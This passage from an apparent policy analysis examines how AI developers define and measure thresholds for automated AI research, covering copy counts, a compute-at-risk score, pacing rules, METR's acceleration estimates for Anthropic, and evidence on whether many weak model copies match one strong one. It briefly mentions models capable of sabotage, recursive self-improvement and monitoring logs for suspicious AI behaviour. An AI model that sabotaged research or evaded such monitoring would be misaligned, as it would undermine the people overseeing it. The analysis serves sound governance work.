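The test covers what models "would be able to" do, so they can meet it even if Anthropic never dismisses anyone or runs that many copies. This allows an early warning, but the company has to extrapolate from smaller projects to the work of a whole department. The cost limit also excludes the expensive systems that Ord describes. A system that could replace every researcher at ten times the price would fail the test, although a rich developer or government might still pay for it.

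Scale plays a smaller role in reporting. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, which must include any internal model it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" on the date the report covers. Anthropic doesn't specify a number of copies here either, but it treats the scale of research as a reason to disclose a model that the public cannot use.

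Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) uses a research team as its unit. Its automation level covers AI that could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "Any team" most naturally means whichever team an evaluator picks, so replacing one team whose work is unusually easy to automate would not be enough. A system that did the work for three times the human cost would satisfy Anthropic's cost limit but perhaps not Google DeepMind's. But a system that could replace any team, yet needed too many chips to replace them all at once, might reach Google DeepMind's level before Anthropic's.

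Once a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability levels, the company's assessors may take into account that small, private deployments can pose much less risk than large or public ones. The company classes internal deployments as "high-risk" based on what employees use the model for, such as automating AI research. Scale therefore affects which safeguards are adequate, but not whether the model has reached the level.

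The company also expects models to accelerate AI research mainly as part of larger systems connected to its workflows. It gives this as a reason against the most expensive security for model weights at its lower AI research level, since a thief would get only one part of the system. It recommends stronger security at the automation level, because someone who obtained such a model and had enough computing power could quickly develop far more powerful ones.

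### A score for ability and reach

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes combining ability and deployment in one number. The model for this is banking regulation, which requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. Effective Compute-at-Risk, or ECAR, is meant to estimate how much damage a misaligned model could do, and a higher score would call for stronger controls. The formula is

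ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the model's effective training compute in FLOP. A measures autonomy from 0 (no ability to act) to 1 (the most autonomous system in the industry). R measures reach from 0 to 1, where 1 is the reach of the most widely deployed model.

Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent inside an AI company. Its training compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has broad access to tools but cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy factor (A) is 0.70. About 400 researchers use it, and it can write to a system that feeds code into other products, so its reach factor (R) is 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, so the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for each factor, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. This raises the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above an illustrative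 limit of 5 × 10²⁵, so disclosing less leads to stricter treatment. The agent also performs poorly on separate measures of testing and reliability. The regulator responds by cutting its connection to the other products and forbidding the company to give it more users or tools until outside evaluators have tested it.

If a company seals off a very capable model completely, R is close to zero, and multiplying by R brings the score close to zero too. This can understate the risk, because the company could connect the model to other systems the next day, or thieves could take it. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for R for any model above a capability threshold and recalculates the score whenever the model's reach changes. Mehta doesn't specify the minimum, but at 0.05, for instance, the agent in the example would still score about 10²⁵ if sealed off.

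ECAR is incomplete as an aggregate measure because C counts only training compute, and nothing else in the formula counts copies or inference compute. If each of the 400 researchers went from running one agent to running a thousand, the score might not change, because R measures the share of users and systems the model could affect. R is also scaled relative to the industry's most widely deployed model. If a competitor doubled that model's reach, R for the research agent would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, although the agent would be no safer. Mehta considers this scaling suitable for monitoring the whole industry, but it is harder to defend as a measure of danger from one company.

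### What would trigger a slower pace

Other proposals would directly limit how companies use computation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace", or control the speed of, automated AI development. They did not specify when this should happen. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week later, gives four options. One is a temporary pause on improving models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computation to serve outside customers.

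Another option would require companies to use at least 70% of their computation for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable, the same research share as in the fleet example. A different rule would restrict which models may help with AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier, without limiting the amount of computation. The most ambitious option would have independent assessors estimate how much each company's activity adds to the risk of human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power, with a limit of perhaps 1% a month.

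These rules are for an industry that the government has already decided to slow down. To estimate the effect of the 70% and 25% minimums, AI Futures Project assumes that they begin when AI fully automates software engineering, so the compute limit applies only after AI reaches a certain capability level. A share also limits growth less than a fixed cap would, because a company that grew from 100,000 to a million chips could increase its research copies from 200,000 to 2 million and still use only 5%. The proposal partly accounts for this by having the government adjust the shares as it measures how fast capabilities are improving.

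IFP would start with a risk threshold set by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI evaluation body. It suggests several possible thresholds without endorsing any: unusually fast improvement from one model to the next, an AI system's discovery of an efficient attack on widely used encryption, or a series of incidents whose combined harm passes some level. A company that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move computation and staff from the riskiest automated research to customers, new applications and safety. The amount of inference would be part of this response, but total inference would not trigger it.

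### Counting only above a capability floor

Serving customers is one of the better uses of computation under both proposals, and this is the main objection to counting that computation. In the example fleet, 95% of the copies, or 3.8 million, are available for customers. Most would probably be writing emails, fixing programs or putting forecasts into spreadsheets. If a regulator limited total tokens, the company with the most popular assistant might reach the limit first, even if its model could do no serious harm. The company could get back under it by turning customers away, but that wouldn't make anyone much safer.

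Supporters of counting total throughput can answer that scale should matter only once a model has passed a capability floor. A million copies of a model that can only fill in spreadsheets would then not trigger the threshold. The floor should be set at a level where a few copies are tolerable but a great many might not be. It must be lower than the level at which a single instance already calls for strong safeguards, because otherwise counting would add nothing.

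If the floor for laboratories X and Y is the ability to complete well-defined pieces of a research project without help, both models pass it, but only Y's enormous fleet exceeds the limit on scale. A higher per-instance threshold is still necessary to cover X, whose stronger model may be capable of sabotage or attractive to thieves even if only one copy is running. A combined rule would therefore ignore scale for models below the floor, count copies or computation for models between the floor and the higher threshold, and require safeguards at any scale for models above the higher threshold.

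Even with a floor, regulators would need a rule for which copies of a capable model to count, since the model that automates AI research may also plan holidays for millions of people. Counting only the 200,000 research copies would be more precise, but it requires determining what each copy is doing. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice. It would also forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, because a company could otherwise pay an outside customer to generate training data with the company's own model and send it back.

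Ord identifies a more general problem. Training-compute thresholds are meant to separate potentially dangerous models from the rest. If a threshold also counts inference compute, the result depends partly on how people use the model, which is harder to regulate. A company in the example could move from 200,000 research copies to 2 million by reassigning chips, long after any pre-release test. A combined rule would need new checks when use changes, much as Mehta would recalculate ECAR when a model's reach changes.

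No one has established how many copies would be too many. Crawley and Tanaka propose finding out by experiment, at least for hacking and replication. A developer would start with a small group of agents in a controlled environment, gradually add more, and measure how their success at hacking changes with their number. The developer could then estimate the critical number before deploying anywhere near that many agents. This number may be lower for more capable agents, so the developer would have to repeat the measurements for each new generation of models.

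## The case for judging the effect on the pace of AI progress

An evaluator can avoid deciding how many copies are too many by looking at what the copies achieve. For AI R&D, this means setting a threshold for how much AI has sped up AI development.

The pace of AI progress matters mainly because it affects every other danger. Anthropic warns in its Responsible Scaling Policy that automating AI R&D could make all the other threats in the policy develop very quickly. Suppose power companies need two years to prepare for a new kind of cyberattack, and models will be capable of it in two years at the usual pace. If the pace doubles, the companies have only one year, regardless of how the laboratory divided its research among model instances.

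The rate of progress is also a practical measure. Anterola and colleagues could estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage each one does. They could not do this for automated AI R&D because there was no precedent from which to estimate the numbers, so they used the rate of progress, which developers can at least measure. Developers can also use the rate to compare laboratories X and Y without settling whether a large fleet of weak instances can match a few strong ones. However, measuring the rate would not warn them of sabotage, which need not speed up progress.

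### How three companies word it

Apart from the test of whether models could replace its research staff, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI R&D requires a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The progress that the company observes or expects must be twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. It must also be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has sustained without such contributions over at least three generations of models. For example, if a company would expect to gain 10 points a year on some index without AI's help, but once sustained 14 without it, progress would have to reach 28 points a year, twice the higher rate.

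The threshold has two further conditions. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or more computation, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. The April 2026 wording, which Anterola and colleagues quote, did not include the comparison with the fastest past rate and required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. Anthropic had changed both points by July, and each change makes the threshold harder to reach.

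At OpenAI's Critical level, AI causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". For example, OpenAI describes a generation like the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, taking four weeks. That implies the same progress took about 20 weeks in 2024. At the faster pace, three generations would fit in three months.

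In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the acceleration level if the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. The definition includes no number, so the company has to judge what counts as substantial.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 2 times | 5 times | "Substantially" |
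| Baseline | Expected pace, and fastest sustained pace, without significant AI help | 2024 | Historical rates |
| Duration | No minimum | Several months | No minimum |
| Role of AI | Plausibly a substantial cause | Cause | Cause |
| Is a forecast enough? | Yes | Not mentioned | No |

### Why 9× becomes 81×

Anthropic uses "double the rate of progress" to mean that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace. In its example, a developer's computation grows 3× in a normal year and its algorithms become 3× as efficient, which together have the effect of 9× as much computation. Two normal years therefore bring 9 × 9 = 81×, and a developer moving at double the rate gets that 81× in one year.

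Progress of this kind multiplies, so its speed depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor. Doubling the speed of 9× yearly progress therefore takes more than 18×. Since log 18 ÷ log 9 is about 1.32, a developer that goes from 9× to 18× a year is moving only about a third faster.

If computation still grows 3× a year, because chips take time to make and install, reaching a total of 81× requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. If AI doubles every researcher's productivity, and algorithmic progress doubles with it, algorithms improve 9× and computation 3×. The total is 27×, only 1.5 times the baseline pace. The true figure could well be lower, because researchers also wait for experiments to finish. Anthropic notes that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

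Large productivity figures therefore do not show that a company has crossed the threshold, and they can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a strict reading, on which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes an effect of that size as very unlikely. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but spends half the day on other things gets through the day's work only 1.6 times as fast.

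### A common floor

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold that all three companies could share. A company would cross it when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

They chose these numbers by comparing OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's condition describes 15 months of normal progress in 3 months. Anthropic's doubling, kept up for a year, produces 24 months of progress in 12. Both are gains of 12 months, but OpenAI's condition requires the gain in a quarter of the time, so meeting it takes more advanced AI. Google DeepMind's "substantially" is vague enough to be compatible. A company that crossed the shared threshold would have little ground for denying that it had crossed its own, and any company could still set a stricter one.

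To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The research group Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the index need not run out of room at the top. The rate of progress is

r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) ÷ (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ).

Cₙ is the score of a company's newest frontier model, meaning one that outscored all of that company's earlier models, and tₙ is its release date. Evaluators compare it with the company's frontier model k releases earlier, where k is the smallest number that puts at least three months between the two. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀, which is the slope of its scores over a fixed past period, such as 2024. The period has to stay fixed because, if evaluators kept updating it, a steady acceleration would also raise the baseline,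 and the ratio might never reach five however fast progress became.

Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published on April 7, 2026. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Its immediate predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, was only 61 days older, so they went back one model further, to Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 on November 24, 2025:

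r = (161 − 145) ÷ 134 days × 365 = 43.58 points a year.

For the baseline they took the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus, with 122 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 138:

r₀ = (138 − 122) ÷ 357 days × 365 = 16.36 points a year.

The ratio is 2.66, well short of the threshold of five. Both steps are 16 points, so the ratio reflects only the time each took, which fell from 357 days to 134. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold in the same 134 days. Measuring from Opus 4.6 instead, and ignoring the three-month rule, raises the ratio only to 3.29.

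A ratio of 2.66 is above Anthropic's factor of two, but it does not show that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold in April, because one jump between models is not a sustained rate and the calculation does not identify what caused the jump. A developer that increased its computation 27-fold in a year, with ordinary algorithmic gains, would also reach 81×, and its scores could look the same as those of a developer that had used AI to improve its algorithms 27-fold.

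Anterola and colleagues suggest that evaluators could check the cause by looking for a break in the trend of computation used for training and experiments, and by seeing whether scores on tests of AI R&D skills were also rising faster. They add that a faster pace might warrant stronger safeguards whatever its cause, since defenders would have less time. This is convincing for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The cause still matters for automated AI R&D, because a speed-up that comes from AI may produce better AI and so a further speed-up, while a burst of spending on chips ends when the money or the chips run out.

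The rule's result also depends on when a company chooses to release a model. If Anthropic had held back the same Mythos Preview for another 134 days, until August 19, the ratio would have halved to 1.33. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but companies do not always publish that date, and outside auditors might have to establish it.

### From "not yet" to "met"

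Anthropic's own threshold became relevant in the second half of 2026. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two.

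METR read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR derived an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it could easily lead readers to think the company was further from the threshold than it was.

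METR's second publication of that day, the "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", covered the company's progress into the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

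Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also applies mainly to tasks with clear answers, and it may not carry over to messier work.

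Access to internal data also let METR examine the cause of the acceleration, which benchmark scores alone don't show. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. These findings fit Anthropic's condition on automation reasonably well. The condition on speed is harder to judge because the confidence interval includes values above and below two.

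Even the top of METR's range, 2.9, is far below the factor of five in the common floor. Anthropic could therefore pass its own threshold long before passing the one that Anterola and colleagues designed for the whole industry.

Readers of the assessment disagreed about what it implied. Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on colleagues' work, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise stayed the same. Including recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and, in Mowshowitz's view, makes that account untenable.

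Anthropic was meanwhile revising its account for investors. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus for the company's share offering. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

In the November 10 version, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and its expectations for future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

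The Mythos 5.2 system card, published the day before, gave the opposite verdict on that one model. Anthropic also wrote in it that the model did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

### A model or a company

Of the two November statements, only the one about the company suits a threshold on the pace of progress. Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2 with the help of earlier models, and Mythos 5.2's own effect on the pace will mostly show in its successors. At release, Anthropic can observe little beyond a period of internal use. System cards could therefore truthfully report that each model in a series has not been seen to double the rate of progress, even if the models together have doubled it.

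For example, Anthropic judged the previous model's ability to accelerate AI R&D to be "in line with current trends" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. That is reassuring only if the trend is slow enough. If each model speeds up research a little more than the last, each can be in line with a trend that is getting steeper. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed baseline for the same reason.

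METR wrote two reports, one on a model and one on the company behind it. To evaluate the model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early version through ordinary programming access and used some information from Anthropic. Its observations date from September 23, although the summary appeared with the system card on November 9. METR found that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, partly because it did well on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI R&D.

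The same early version appears in the company-wide assessment as "Model 3 Early", one of several models whose scores help show how fast Anthropic is moving. METR refers readers of the evaluation to that assessment for its broader understanding of automation at the company, which is based on much more internal information. METR considered the model unlikely to automate the research by itself, but the model's scores still contributed to the evidence that research had roughly doubled in speed.

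Anthropic's unit of judgement has widened over the year. Its February 2026 risk report, as METR summarised it, covered the risk from "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model". By August METR was judging all the models Anthropic had on a given date, and by November Anthropic based its determination on its progress and on models it had yet to build. This last basis best fits a threshold on pace, but it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

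### Warning after the fact

The most serious objection to an effect threshold is that it can be crossed only after the effect has happened. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished. OpenAI recognises this when it calls acceleration a lagging indicator. Under OpenAI's Critical level, a company that waited for three months of progress at five times the 2024 pace would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the safeguards became due. Anthropic has admitted that it previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards, which suggests that even a company with full access to its own data has this problem.

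Anterola and colleagues see an advantage in the delay. If a company's scores show a fivefold speed-up caused by AI, the pace is likely to increase again once the newest model is used in the research, so the company can hardly complain that the alarm was premature. That makes the rule acceptable as a minimum, but it doesn't give early warning, and a company that relied on it alone would start preparing late.

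Setting the threshold low helps because, if acceleration builds up gradually, a company reaches a twofold speedup before a fivefold one. METR's review somewhat supports this approach, since the evaluators thought Anthropic might have crossed its threshold in July but still considered the risk of catastrophe low. They describe Anthropic's threshold as an "early warning threshold". Anthropic also suggests in its policy that even earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. A low threshold offers less protection if progress goes from slightly fast to extremely fast between two measurements.

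The words "observe or expect" also let Anthropic act on a forecast, as it did in November, without waiting for future models' scores. Neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's wording provides for this, though either company could still prepare early.

A forecast is much harder to verify than a measurement. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of how future models would perform but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them. The evidence METR saw often had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

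A company could also use the freedom to forecast to avoid the threshold, by repeatedly predicting a speed-up slightly below twofold. Outsiders would find that as hard to refute as Anthropic's actual determination. Anthropic had some reason to be cautious because investors might sue over a risk it had failed to disclose, but its policy alone doesn't create that pressure.

An early determination is useful only if the company uses the extra time. At this threshold Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, and better internal testing of its safeguards. It recommends that the whole industry adopt further measures, including internal controls that bind even a company's chief executive,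 but does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone. On November 10 it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

Twenty days later Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with an outline for legislation. One of its five principles is a set of speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human help. Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring speed, so such a law would probably need something like an effect threshold. Another principle is to place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to employees', which would help with forecasts that a company will not publish.

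Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause may well reduce the risk of misuse by customers. But if Anthropic keeps improving its models internally, outsiders who calculate its pace from release dates will wrongly conclude that its progress has slowed.

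## Whether many copies can replace one more capable instance

Laboratory Y, with its large fleet of a modest model, can match laboratory X only if weak instances together can do things that none can do alone. If they can, a model may stay below a per-instance threshold while a fleet of its copies does the work the threshold was meant to catch. Otherwise, testing one instance misses little, however large the fleet. Whether combining instances helps in this way depends on the task, and simple probability explains much of the difference between tasks.

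### Many attempts at one task

Suppose an instance has a 2% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A system that makes 100 attempts can therefore usually solve the problem, provided that someone can pick out the successful attempt. Without a way to do that, an answer chosen at random is still right only 2% of the time.

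The calculation also assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. If the model instead solves a tenth of the problems 20% of the time and never solves the rest, its average is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem will solve only about 10% of them, and adding more copies won't raise that share.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested repeated attempts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. But two common ways of choosing among the answers, majority voting and a reward model (a second model trained to score answers), stopped improving at about 100 attempts. Majority voting will not select a correct answer that appears only once in several thousand attempts.

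Programmers can run tests on each attempt, but tests sometimes accept a wrong program. Suppose 2% of attempts are right, and the tests accept all of those and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 attempts, 200 right programs and 98 wrong ones would pass, so 67% of the programs that pass would be right. If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs, that figure drops to 29%. Making more attempts doesn't change these percentages.

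*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a limit to what repeated attempts can achieve on two sets of programming problems whose tests covered only some cases. Weaker models also tended to produce more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts would let them match the first attempt of a sufficiently strong model. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also found that less accurate models had higher rates of false passes, on three more programming benchmarks.

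Mathematics can avoid the problem because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so a wrong proof does not pass. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports that an AI agent using Lean resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. The other 344 problems stayed open, so a perfect check was not enough by itself.

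For questions without a check, people often let several instances vote. This works badly when they make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, n votes are worth only

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, a formula that *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies to families of related models. With a correlation of 0.3, ten votes are worth 2.7 independent ones and 100 are worth 3.3. A million are also worth 3.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that adding equally correlated models can leave the error rate at a floor above zero.

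In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Copies of one model would probably share even more of their mistakes than these different models did.

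### Long chains of steps

Many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a company's network, consist of a long series of steps that must all succeed. An instance that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 200 steps in a row with probability 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If a reliable check catches each failed step and a second instance independently retries it once, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.04% of the time. The chance of completing all 200 steps is then 0.9996²⁰⁰, or 92%.

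Small changes in the assumptions remove much of this gain.

| Assumption for each step | Chance of completing 200 steps |
|---|---|
| No retry | 2% |
| One independent retry, perfect check | 92% |
| One independent retry, but the check misses 10% of errors | 62% |
| Perfect check, but the retry repeats the error half the time | 13% |
| One of the 200 steps is beyond the model | 0% |

Supporters of per-instance thresholds have in mind the case in the last row. Their critics worry about the case in the second row, because the same model produces both the 2% and the 92%.

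Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Each instance of a small, cheap model chose a single move, and further instances voted on it until one answer was three votes ahead.

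In the worst case, where all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance of completing s steps is

(1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ,

where p is the chance that one vote is right and k is the required lead. Suppose one vote in a thousand is wrong. Without voting, the model would almost certainly fail within several thousand moves. A lead of two gives about a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability is surprisingly cheap if errors are independent.

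The system made all the moves without an error. But the instances did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle, because Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt. Errors were also correlated across instances. Some moves attracted far more wrong votes than chance would explain, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system removed some of these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or wrongly formatted. The result is good evidence that many copies can reliably carry out a known plan, but the experiment did not test whether they could have found the plan themselves.

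Copies can vote on a move at the same time, but the next move has to wait for the result. At two seconds a move, the puzzle would take 24 days with any number of copies. Most large jobs also have some steps that must happen in sequence. If those steps make up a tenth of the job, 1,000 copies finish it at most 9.9 times as fast as one copy, and no number of copies can make it ten times as fast.

Working in sequence can also improve the result, because later attempts can build on earlier ones. *SPROUT* (2026) compared parallel and sequential attempts on 113 software tasks, using the small model GPT-5.6 Luna. With up to eight parallel branches after a single review of a failed attempt, the system solved 76.1% of the tasks. With up to eight successive rounds of review and revision, it solved 91.2% and used about 30% fewer tokens. Increasing the number of parallel branches to 32 raised the parallel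 result only to 77.9%.

### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team of agents usually beats a single agent that answers once, but it also uses more computation, so the comparison is weak evidence that teamwork itself helps. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine published studies for this problem. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer, the advantage vanished or reversed once the single agent could also make several attempts. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A simple vote among five agents that never communicated reached 74.7%, with less computation than the debate.

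In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. At every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent came first or was statistically tied with the best team. They argue that an agent's message is derived from what the agent has read, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the original text and may well contain less. The argument holds strictly only for an agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads. Real models overlook things in long or confusing texts, and a team that splits up the reading may do better in those cases.

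Whether extra agents help depends heavily on the kind of task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computation. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63%, against 35% for one agent, because its members could research different sources at the same time. On planning in a crafting game, where each action depends on the one before, a single agent scored 57% and the teams scored between 17% and 35%. One agent could finish an item in three moves, while a team used its computation to divide up and discuss work that did not need dividing. Across tasks, adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

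These results come from fairly small teams of older models. The best recent evidence for large numbers is *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which compared 100 agents working alone with ten separate teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum. All the agents ran the same small open model and had twelve hours for each of twelve tasks, such as speeding up programs, writing computer-checkable proofs and exploiting flaws in a browser. An automatic scorer picked the best result. The teams of ten won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

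Their explanation is partly statistical. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

The expected best result grows very slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 adds only about 1.3 standard deviations, whereas raising the mean raises the best result by the same amount. Sharing notes did raise the mean. On one machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 and the best of ten scored 69.1, but teams of ten that shared notes averaged 79.0. Giving one agent more time helped much less. Doubling its session from six hours to twelve raised its average from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents that shared notes for six hours, the same twelve agent-hours in total, gained 5.4 points.

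In a test close to the contest between laboratories X and Y, Wang and colleagues compared teams of the small model with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. On Carleson Formalization, a task in which agents write computer-checkable mathematics, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat a team of ten small-model agents. But eight teams cost the same as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, and at that scale the teams reached 52.0 points against 47.9. The small model's teams won on four of the eight tasks compared. Running the stronger model more times added little because its scores hardly varied between runs.

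On that task, a lone agent running the small model scored 3.5 points out of 100 on average, and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. An evaluator who gave one instance one attempt would have concluded that the model could barely do the task. This is a serious problem for per-instance thresholds, at least for tasks with an automatic scorer, which all twelve tasks had.

Adding more copies is a poorer substitute for capability when the work needs judgement throughout. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs whose source code they could not see. Teams did better than a lone agent but cost three to seven times as much. The researchers then combined a strong lead agent with cheap, weaker workers. When the workers explored how the program behaved and the lead wrote the code, the team achieved 47.5% of an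 all-strong team's improvement for 13.9% of its extra cost. When the weak workers wrote the code, the team did worse than the strong agent alone.

The largest teams have mostly had more computation than the single agents they were compared with, so their results are better evidence about speed than about capability. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave between one and 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild pandoc, a document converter. One agent's version passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents reached 50.9%, and 1,024 agents reached 55.1%, so the last eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points. A single agent given 1,024 times as long might have done as well or better, but it would have needed more than eight months.

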